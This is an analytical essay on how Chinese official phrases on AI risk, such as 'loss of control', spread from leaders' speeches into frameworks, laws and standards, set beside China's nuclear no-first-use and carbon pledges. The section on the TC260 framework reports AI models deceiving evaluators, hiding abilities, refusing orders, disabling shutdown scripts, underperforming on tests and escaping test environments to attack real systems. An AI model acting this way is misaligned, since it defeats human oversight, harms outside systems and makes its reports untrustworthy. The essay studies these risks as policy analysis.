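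A change to an official phrase is more informative than another repetition because someone had to propose it and overcome colleagues who had reasons to keep the old wording. Qian Gang argues in *Watchwords the life of the party* (China Media Project, 2012) that party phrases reflect the outcome of power struggles, and that even small changes can signal a political shift. He adds that the party is "in a sense held hostage" by its own vocabulary.

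In the autumn of 1966, Mao wanted to condemn the policies of Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state. Schoenhals reports that Mao hesitated to use the usual label, "counter-revolutionary", because it might alienate senior leaders whose support he needed. The party press instead used "bourgeois reactionary line", a phrase that a student leader had coined. A reader who noticed the unusual label could have guessed that Mao's position was less secure than it looked.

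But a new phrase doesn't always predict policy. In 2013 the party announced that markets would play a "decisive" role in allocating resources, where it had previously said "fundamental". The change was evidence of what reformers had won in the party's official language, and many foreign economists expected bold reforms. Instead, over the next few years, banks shifted their lending from private companies to state-owned ones, as the economist Nicholas Lardy documented in 2019.

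Counting words is even less reliable. Many analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Wang objects that how often a word appears in one document shows neither its importance nor whether it is an official formulation. David Bandurski of the China Media Project makes a similar point about minzhu (民主), the word for "democracy", which can mean several things in a single report by Xi.

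A more basic objection is that officials can repeat phrases and ignore them. Marinelli (2013), in *Jiang Zemin's Discourse on Intellectuals*, argues that official language went through a "hollowing out" after Mao's death and lost its connection with reality. The party has complained of something similar under Xi. In 2018 an editor at the People's Daily urged officials to oppose "false loyalty", meaning declaring support without acting on it. Approved phrases therefore restrict what officials say in public much more than what they do.

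### How China's AI phrases have changed

| Phrase | Chinese | Early official use | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and controllable | 安全、可靠、可控 | Government's national AI plan, 2017 | Xi at Politburo study sessions, 2018 and 2025 |
| Always under human control | 始终处于人类控制之下 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee, 2021 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023; Xi in Shanghai, 2026 |
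| Loss of control | 失控 | National AI safety framework, 2025 | Xi in Shanghai, 2026 |

"Safe, reliable and controllable" is the oldest of these phrases and the weakest evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) says the context suggests that leaders who used it were thinking more of national security and China's control over its own technology than of how AI systems behave. The official English summary of Xi's Shanghai speech, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), has only "secure and controllable". The omission of "reliable", the word that most clearly describes how well a system works, probably means little, because the text is a translated summary and Chinese officials have long used the shorter phrase as well.

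The meaning of "always under human control" has shifted, though its wording hasn't changed. In the 2021 norms, the phrase ended a passage about people's right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, which was partly about consumer protection. The 2023 initiative used the same Chinese words but addressed them to developers. By 2026 Xi was linking the phrase to laws, monitoring and early warning, which are tasks for governments. Sheehan regards the 2023 text as the point when the party's top leaders endorsed the principle.

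The move to "loss of control" (失控) is a larger change. An official can call for controllable AI without admitting that it might escape control, whereas 失控 refers directly to that failure. The 2025 edition of the national AI safety framework included "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) among its principles, and Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai ten months later.

Qian sorts political terms by colour. Dark red terms are left over from Mao's time, light red terms are the party's approved vocabulary, light blue terms are allowed in the media but rarely used by senior leaders, and dark blue terms are forbidden. On this scale, Xi moved 失控 ("loss of control") from light blue towards light red, which makes it riskier for officials to dismiss the danger. "Extinction", which some Chinese scientists use, is still light blue.

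However, Xi was speaking for himself at an international conference, and Wang gives the most authority to documents the leadership approves collectively. The next party congress is due in 2027. If its report included a warning about losing control of AI, that would be much stronger evidence of an agreed position than another speech to foreign guests.

Comparisons of this kind require the official text. In his published speech, Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", but The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reported in *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) that he wanted to stop autonomous systems operating "beyond meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, so a reader who relied on the paraphrase might think Xi had taken a position in that debate.

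### What anquan can mean

Sheehan notes that anquan means both safety and security, so it can refer to extreme risks from AI, protecting models from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. In the official English text of the Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asks how to "ensure security" when algorithms take part in decisions. An AI researcher would probably have written "safety".

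The text around an official phrase sometimes narrows its meaning. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appeared in a list with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan therefore concluded that the committee had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But within weeks, party publications had given the clause different emphases. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

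The Cyberspace Administration of China gave these phrases another meaning in the AI safety standards it released in March 2025, which took effect that November. Colville of the China Media Project found that the standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and some academic research as a possible form of terrorism.

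Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. In the sample questions, this topic falls under "undermining national unity". The chatbots from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all praised the government's work, but only Alibaba's recommended any programmes.

Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the domestic safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to these standards. Colville infers that the companies' promise of AI anquan puts political security first. That goes somewhat too far, because the standards come from a content regulator and don't show what scientists or other ministries mean by the word. But they show that a phrase can change companies' behaviour without making a catastrophe any less likely. A company could meet its anquan obligations by preventing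 its chatbot from discussing Taiwan, even if nobody had tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

Other slogans have changed in a similar way. Soon after Xi introduced the "China Dream", his phrase for national revival, the state journalists' association and official media held a forum that linked the slogan to control of the press, according to the China Media Project.

Pairing development with security leaves officials even more room. Wang observes that party phrases often join two competing aims and tell officials to pursue both. A regulator who wants to delay a model can quote the half about security, while a ministry that wants growth can quote the half about development. Supporters of faster development can even cite security themselves. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".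 An official can therefore argue against almost any safety measure without rejecting anquan.

### The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

China's nuclear policy is a much longer test of whether official words bind a government. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never "at any time or under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. China gave up nothing by declaring this, and no foreigner can verify it. Chinese governments have repeated the declaration in nearly the same words ever since.

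The pledge fits how China organized its nuclear forces for decades. It kept a small arsenal, generally stored warheads apart from missiles, and trained its missile troops to survive a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Its military textbooks describe nuclear operations as counterattacks. A country that planned to strike first would have wanted more weapons and higher readiness.

But the pledge may not have caused these choices. The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in 2010 that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter attack and resist coercion, for which a small force was enough. The pledge and the small arsenal could both have followed from this belief. In that case the pledge was informative because it was sincere, and we can't tell whether it would have bound leaders who thought differently.

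The better evidence of constraint comes from the 2000s, when some Chinese officers and scholars questioned the no-first-use policy. They worried that the United States could use conventional weapons to destroy China's nuclear forces or a target such as the Three Gorges Dam. Some argued for exceptions, or said that such an attack should count as first use. They mostly tried to reinterpret the pledge, as the theory of official formulations would predict. The government's 2006 defence white paper then restated the pledge without conditions, which largely settled the public argument but did not prevent later ones.

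In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu departed from the pledge by telling foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with conventional ones in a war over Taiwan. The foreign ministry called this his personal view, and he reportedly received an official reprimand.

Foreign analysts also learned that they could easily misread a change of wording. The 2013 defence white paper left out the pledge, and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment asked in the New York Times whether China was changing its policy. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese general, replied that it was not, and the 2015 white paper restored the pledge.

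Doubters have good reasons not to rely on China's no-first-use pledge in a war. Chinese leaders might break it to survive if they faced defeat over Taiwan or the loss of their nuclear forces to conventional strikes. The pledge also leaves open what counts as first use. And China's forces have changed in ways that make the pledge harder to believe. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024, and reported that it was preparing its forces to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead landed. Launching on warning doesn't strictly break the pledge, but a false alarm could lead China to strike first by mistake.

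The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982. Military documents that became public after the Cold War showed that its alliance had kept planning for early nuclear strikes, and Russia formally dropped the promise in 1993. A government can evidently repeat such a pledge in public while its armed forces prepare to break it.

Even so, the nuclear pledge is far more demanding than any of China's phrases about AI. It specifies who will refrain from doing what and allows no exceptions, so Zhu's remark contradicted it. A Chinese laboratory could release a poorly tested model, and its director could still say that AI was "always under human control". The closest equivalent in AI is the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese general who wanted to hand that decision to a machine would have to argue openly against the statement or claim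 that the machine's decision was a human one.

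## How leaders' words become work for ministries

Approved phrases restrict what Chinese officials can argue, but they also give officials work to do. One principle in the latest edition of China's national guidance on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi had listed the same measures in the same order in Shanghai two months earlier. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

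A leader's phrase usually goes through several stages before it affects a company. First, a party body repeats it in a document that officials must carry out, such as a decision of the Central Committee. Agencies then compete to take charge, because the job brings staff, money and influence. The winning ministry or the State Council, China's cabinet, writes a plan that divides the work into tasks. Standards committees define the terms, so that companies know what to test and regulators know what to check. Finally, provincial and city officials, whose promotions depend partly on meeting targets from above, decide which companies to subsidize or inspect.

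Emergency planning for AI has reached China's standards committees. In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a national emergency plan that listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Two months later, at the Politburo's study session on AI, Xi called for an emergency response system. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the standards committee TC260 that September published a guide to classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, but the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models.

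### When officials act and when they wait

How officials respond to an instruction depends partly on its wording. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang sorted central directives issued since 1978 by colour. Black directives clearly state what officials can do, red ones clearly state what they can't, and grey ones are ambiguous about both.

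Leaders may have good reasons to be vague. Ang found that grey directives encourage officials to experiment, while black ones endorse selected policies so that others adopt them widely. *How Beijing Commands* (Green, 2023), a summary of Ang's paper, gives Deng Xiaoping's "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as an example of deliberate vagueness. Under such a slogan, a city could try out private business before Beijing had to say whether it was allowed.

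Officials who receive a grey directive must also guess what their superiors want. In *Decoding Xi Jinping*, Ang (2021) asked how bureaucrats would interpret "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for reducing inequality. An official who guesses wrong may offend local companies without gaining anything.

Suppose an official can respond to his leaders' phrase about AI risk by doing nothing, issuing voluntary guidelines or imposing binding rules. To use invented numbers, binding rules gain him 3 if the leaders turn out to be serious but lose him 5 if they aren't, while guidelines gain him 2 or lose him 1. He will do nothing if he thinks the chance that they are serious is below a third, impose binding rules if he puts it above 80%, and issue guidelines if it is in between. One would therefore expect officials who think their leaders are probably serious, but aren't sure, to issue a long series of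 voluntary documents on AI.

By Ang's scheme, most Chinese instructions about AI risk are grey, while those about AI growth are closer to black. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. The targets were for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can count users, but they have no agreed way to measure whether AI is under human control, so an official who has to choose between the two instructions knows that his superiors can more easily check the one about growth.

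### What followed Xi's carbon pledge

On 22 September 2020 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality, removing as much carbon dioxide as it emits, before 2060. As with his warnings about AI, Xi gave up nothing by making the pledge, and no one outside China could enforce it. Chinese officials have had six years to act on it, so it is a useful guide to how much work such statements can lead to.

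The early stages went quickly. In December 2020 the party's annual economic meeting made the pledge one of the main tasks for the following year. In March 2021 the legislature approved a five-year plan with a target of cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 18% by 2025. In May Vice Premier Han Zheng chaired the first meeting of a leading group, a committee of senior officials that coordinates ministries. In July China opened a national carbon market for power companies.

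Many local officials acted before they had a national plan to follow. Some shut energy-hungry factories wholesale, and some banks abruptly stopped lending to coal power projects. On 30 July 2021 the Politburo told officials to correct "campaign-style" carbon reduction and to build the new before discarding the old (先立后破). But in August the planning agency publicly warned nine provinces whose energy use per unit of output had risen in the first half of the year, when it was supposed to fall. Several provinces put their numerical energy targets ahead of the Politburo's call for restraint and cut power to factories to meet them, while coal shortages caused power cuts elsewhere.

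The State Council published its action plan for peaking carbon emissions in October 2021, thirteen months after Xi's speech. Ministries then wrote plans for industry, energy, construction and other sectors.

The results have been mixed. In December 2020 Xi promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and China reached that figure in July 2024. But power cuts in 2021 frightened the leadership, and the government turned back to coal. In 2022 officials approved about 106 gigawatts of new coal power, more than four times as much as the year before, according to two groups that track such projects, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre, estimated that China fell well short of its 18% target.

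Xi's speech was one of several causes of the progress that followed. A team at Tsinghua University under Xie Zhenhua, China's veteran climate negotiator, had already been studying how to cut emissions over the coming decades. Solar panels were also getting cheaper, and Chinese companies made most of them. The pledge had the most effect where it suited China's industrial policy and the least where it threatened the power supply. If AI follows the same pattern, warnings about risk will lead to safety standards and a testing industry long before they delay an important model.

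Carbon is also easier to manage than AI risk. A ministry can divide a national emissions target among provinces and measure the results, however imperfectly, but it can't set provincial quotas for human control over AI.

### The AI documents from 2024 to 2026

Since July 2024 party and state bodies have put wording about AI risk into a series of domestic documents:

| Date | Document | New wording on AI risk | Issued by | Deadline |
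|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Oversight systems for AI safety | Central Committee | 2029, for all its reforms |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI might copy itself and seek power | TC260 | None |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | AI security incidents among national emergencies | Central Committee and State Council | None |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Politburo | None |
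| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "Preventing loss of control" as a principle | TC260 | None |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | Legislature's Standing Committee | In force from January 2026 |
| October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | AI among the fields where China must build national security capacity | Central Committee | 2030, the end of the plan |
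| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Recursive self-improvement; shared norms for catastrophic risk | TC260 | None |

None of these documents created a specific new legal duty for AI developers. The Third Plenum's clause came closest to ordering one. Sheehan's suggested, more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds like an instruction to write rules. But the Central Committee didn't say which agency should write them, and several were competing to lead on AI.

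The Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new article on AI mostly lists what the state should support and strengthen. The newsletter AI Safety in China described the article as a policy signal that placed no new binding obligations on developers, and as part of a strategy of adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. The State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025.

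The five-year plan mainly repeated existing language. At the closed study session in April 2025, Xi had asked officials to improve laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules for AI. The Central Committee repeated all four items in its recommendations that October. Guo Jiakun used them again at a press conference in September 2026 to tell foreign reporters what China was doing about AI risk, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). No one attached a date to any of the four items during those seventeen months.

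### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's framework is the most detailed of these documents. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee issued the first two versions to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. So a diplomatic text became the official reason for domestic guidance within a year. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the initiative was just for foreigners, because Chinese drafters like to cite a leader's text whatever their real reasons for writing.

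TC260 already wrote in the first version that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In version 2.0, TC260 added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things. Experts wrote on the regulator's website that the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

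Version 2.0 also had more practical advice on returning a model to an earlier version during development and recording what a system did once it was in use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treated the framework as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers think, not what the Politburo thinks.

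In version 3.0, TC260 stopped treating the danger as purely a matter for the future. The committee wrote in the preface that AI has already shown (已显现出) a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升的自加速态势), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that can then improve themselves further. It left open whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control (会否超出人类的预判和掌控), but wrote that the question needs attention and vigilance.

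The committee then listed what models might do to complete a task, including taking system permissions without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and refusing users' orders. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had likewise got around a British test environment in August, according to The Standard.

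TC260 evidently wanted some foreigners to read these passages, because it put a full English translation in the same document. But foreigners rarely read Chinese technical guidance, so impressing them seems an unlikely reason to write passages this elaborate. The committee also included Beijing's other concerns. It called promoting AI innovation the "top priority" (第一要务), Jiang Zemin's phrase for development, and it listed foreign export controls among AI's safety risks.

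The framework also helps explain Xi's reference in Shanghai to "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which Rebecca Arcesati had taken as a possible hint of technical concern. TC260 uses the same two categories. In version 3.0, inherent risks include deceptive models, but also biased data and interrupted chip supplies. Secondary risks (衍生) include AI's escape from human control, along with effects on society and the environment. Xi's use of the terms is therefore good evidence that his speechwriters knew the framework, but weaker evidence that he was thinking about flaws in the models.

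### Whether leaders' words came first

If leaders' words drove the rules, new terms should appear in speeches before they appear in technical documents, and some did. Xi called for monitoring, warning and emergency response before TC260 published its guide to AI incidents. Version 3.0 repeats a sentence from his Shanghai speech almost word for word, and takes up his four "questions of the times" about AI and his proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

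Other terms, such as "loss of control", were in TC260's framework before Xi used them publicly about AI. The category of inherent risk dates from version 1.0, and the law professor Wen Yuheng said in an interview on China Central Television that version 2.0 had added more on secondary risks. So Xi's speech can't have been the source of either category.

Scientists had raised the most striking idea, recursive self-improvement, years before. In 2021, Gao Wen of Peking University, Huang Tiejun and others warned that an AI system able to improve itself could cause an "intelligence explosion" with catastrophic results unless people took countermeasures. Gao had unusual access to the leadership. As of August 2024, according to Sheehan, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. Even so, the idea took five years to reach the preface of a national framework.

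Advances in the technology probably explain much of that delay. Self-improving AI was a theoretical worry in 2021, but by 2026 developers were reporting that AI did much of their programming. The behaviour in TC260's box also came from tests and incidents, not from anything Xi had said. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in official thinking largely to technical progress, and secondarily to groups in China that had raised the subject and won some attention from leaders. He said the government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind.

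Publication dates can mislead, because the same advisers may work on a leader's speech and a technical standard at the same time. If Xi hadn't mentioned AI risk in Shanghai, a third version of TC260's framework would very likely have appeared anyway, with most of the same risks in it. TC260 had published a version every September since 2024, and OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. Xi's speech probably affected the wording of the principles, and it may help officials more in the next stage, when they ask companies to do something expensive.

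The carbon pledge also began with experts. Xie's team could recommend a date for carbon neutrality, but only Xi could commit every ministry to it. Xi has yet to make a comparable decision about AI risk.

### Reading policy changes in the People's Daily

Outsiders could judge cause and effect better if they could detect a change in the leadership's priorities before it appeared in policy. The economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong designed their Policy Change Index, published in 2018, to detect such changes in the People's Daily. They reasoned that the party uses its newspaper to prepare officials and the public for a new policy, so the paper's coverage should change before the policy does.

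Chan and Zhong trained a computer program on five years of articles to predict which ones the editors had put on the front page. They tested it on articles from the next three months. If the editors' priorities stay the same, the program should do about as well on the new articles as on other articles from the original five years. The index is the difference between the two scores. For instance, if the program scored 0.70 on the old articles and 0.68 on the new ones, the index would be 0.02, and little would have changed. A score of 0.50 on the new articles would give an index of 0.20 and suggest that the editors were promoting different subjects. A researcher can read the articles that the program misjudged to find out which subjects those were.

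Chan and Zhong's data started in 1946, which let them calculate the index from 1951 onwards. They found that it rose before major changes such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958, and the market reforms that began in 1978. Their method also avoids a weakness of counting words like "security", because the program uses information about where an article appears and nobody has to choose the words in advance.

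However, China has had few policy changes on that scale, and Chan and Zhong knew when they had happened, so some matches between the index and history could be luck. The index also doesn't show whether officials later carried out the policy. The main difficulty for AI risk is that the program assesses the newspaper as a whole. There are so few articles on runaway AI that editors could move them all to the front page without changing the index much. A version trained only on articles about AI would have too few front-page examples to learn from.

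### Where the work stops

A technical framework affects companies only if someone turns it into requirements. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, TC260 published a list in January 2025 of the standards it planned to write for version 1.0 of its framework. It then issued version 2.0 without a matching list, and the newsletter predicted that a new working group would take on the job. If the committee revises the framework every September, the people writing the detailed standards may always be working from an old edition.

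Wen told China Central Television that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators can judge companies against it. A Chinese company that needs a regulator's approval for its next chatbot may therefore take it seriously. This informal pressure is hard for outsiders to measure, but three of the leading developers had still not published safety frameworks by mid-2026.

China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers generative AI to the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. But the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. They therefore don't fully cover the danger in TC260's preface, because a company could use a powerful model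 to design its successor for months before offering either to the public.

Several agencies claim a role in managing AI risk, and they focus on different dangers. The internet regulator, which guides TC260, has long been most concerned with content. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, helps write standards, tests models and organizes companies' safety pledges. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT has a list of frontier risks that includes "alignment resistance" and AI that develops self-awareness. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 about American models that might attack Chinese infrastructure. A company could therefore satisfy one agency without addressing the risks that concern another.

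According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on 8 May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. But the policy's full title shows that the agencies wanted to promote agents as well as regulate them.

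The strongest competing instruction is to promote growth. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety describes AI Plus as a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮) that needs a "safety core" (安全内核) for the industry to keep growing. A ministry that accepts this argument will support tests that make customers trust Chinese AI, but it has little reason to support a test that might stop a leading company from releasing its best model. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer suggested that a major security incident might change how Beijing handles models that anyone can download.

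Chinese regulators have delayed AI products before. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. Many of the chatbots came out after the rules took effect that August. The rules dealt largely with content, which the regulator understood and cared about. The delay is evidence that the state can make companies wait, but not that it would do so over a danger no Chinese user has yet experienced.

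The first real test of whether leaders' words shape policy on AI agents may be a mandatory national standard, which would have legal force. Officials had approved the project by the end of July 2026, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters require developers to prove that they can stop an agent that resists, "preventing loss of control" will have become a legal duty. The drafters could instead set only rules on passwords and permissions, which would make agents safer without addressing the danger that Xi described.
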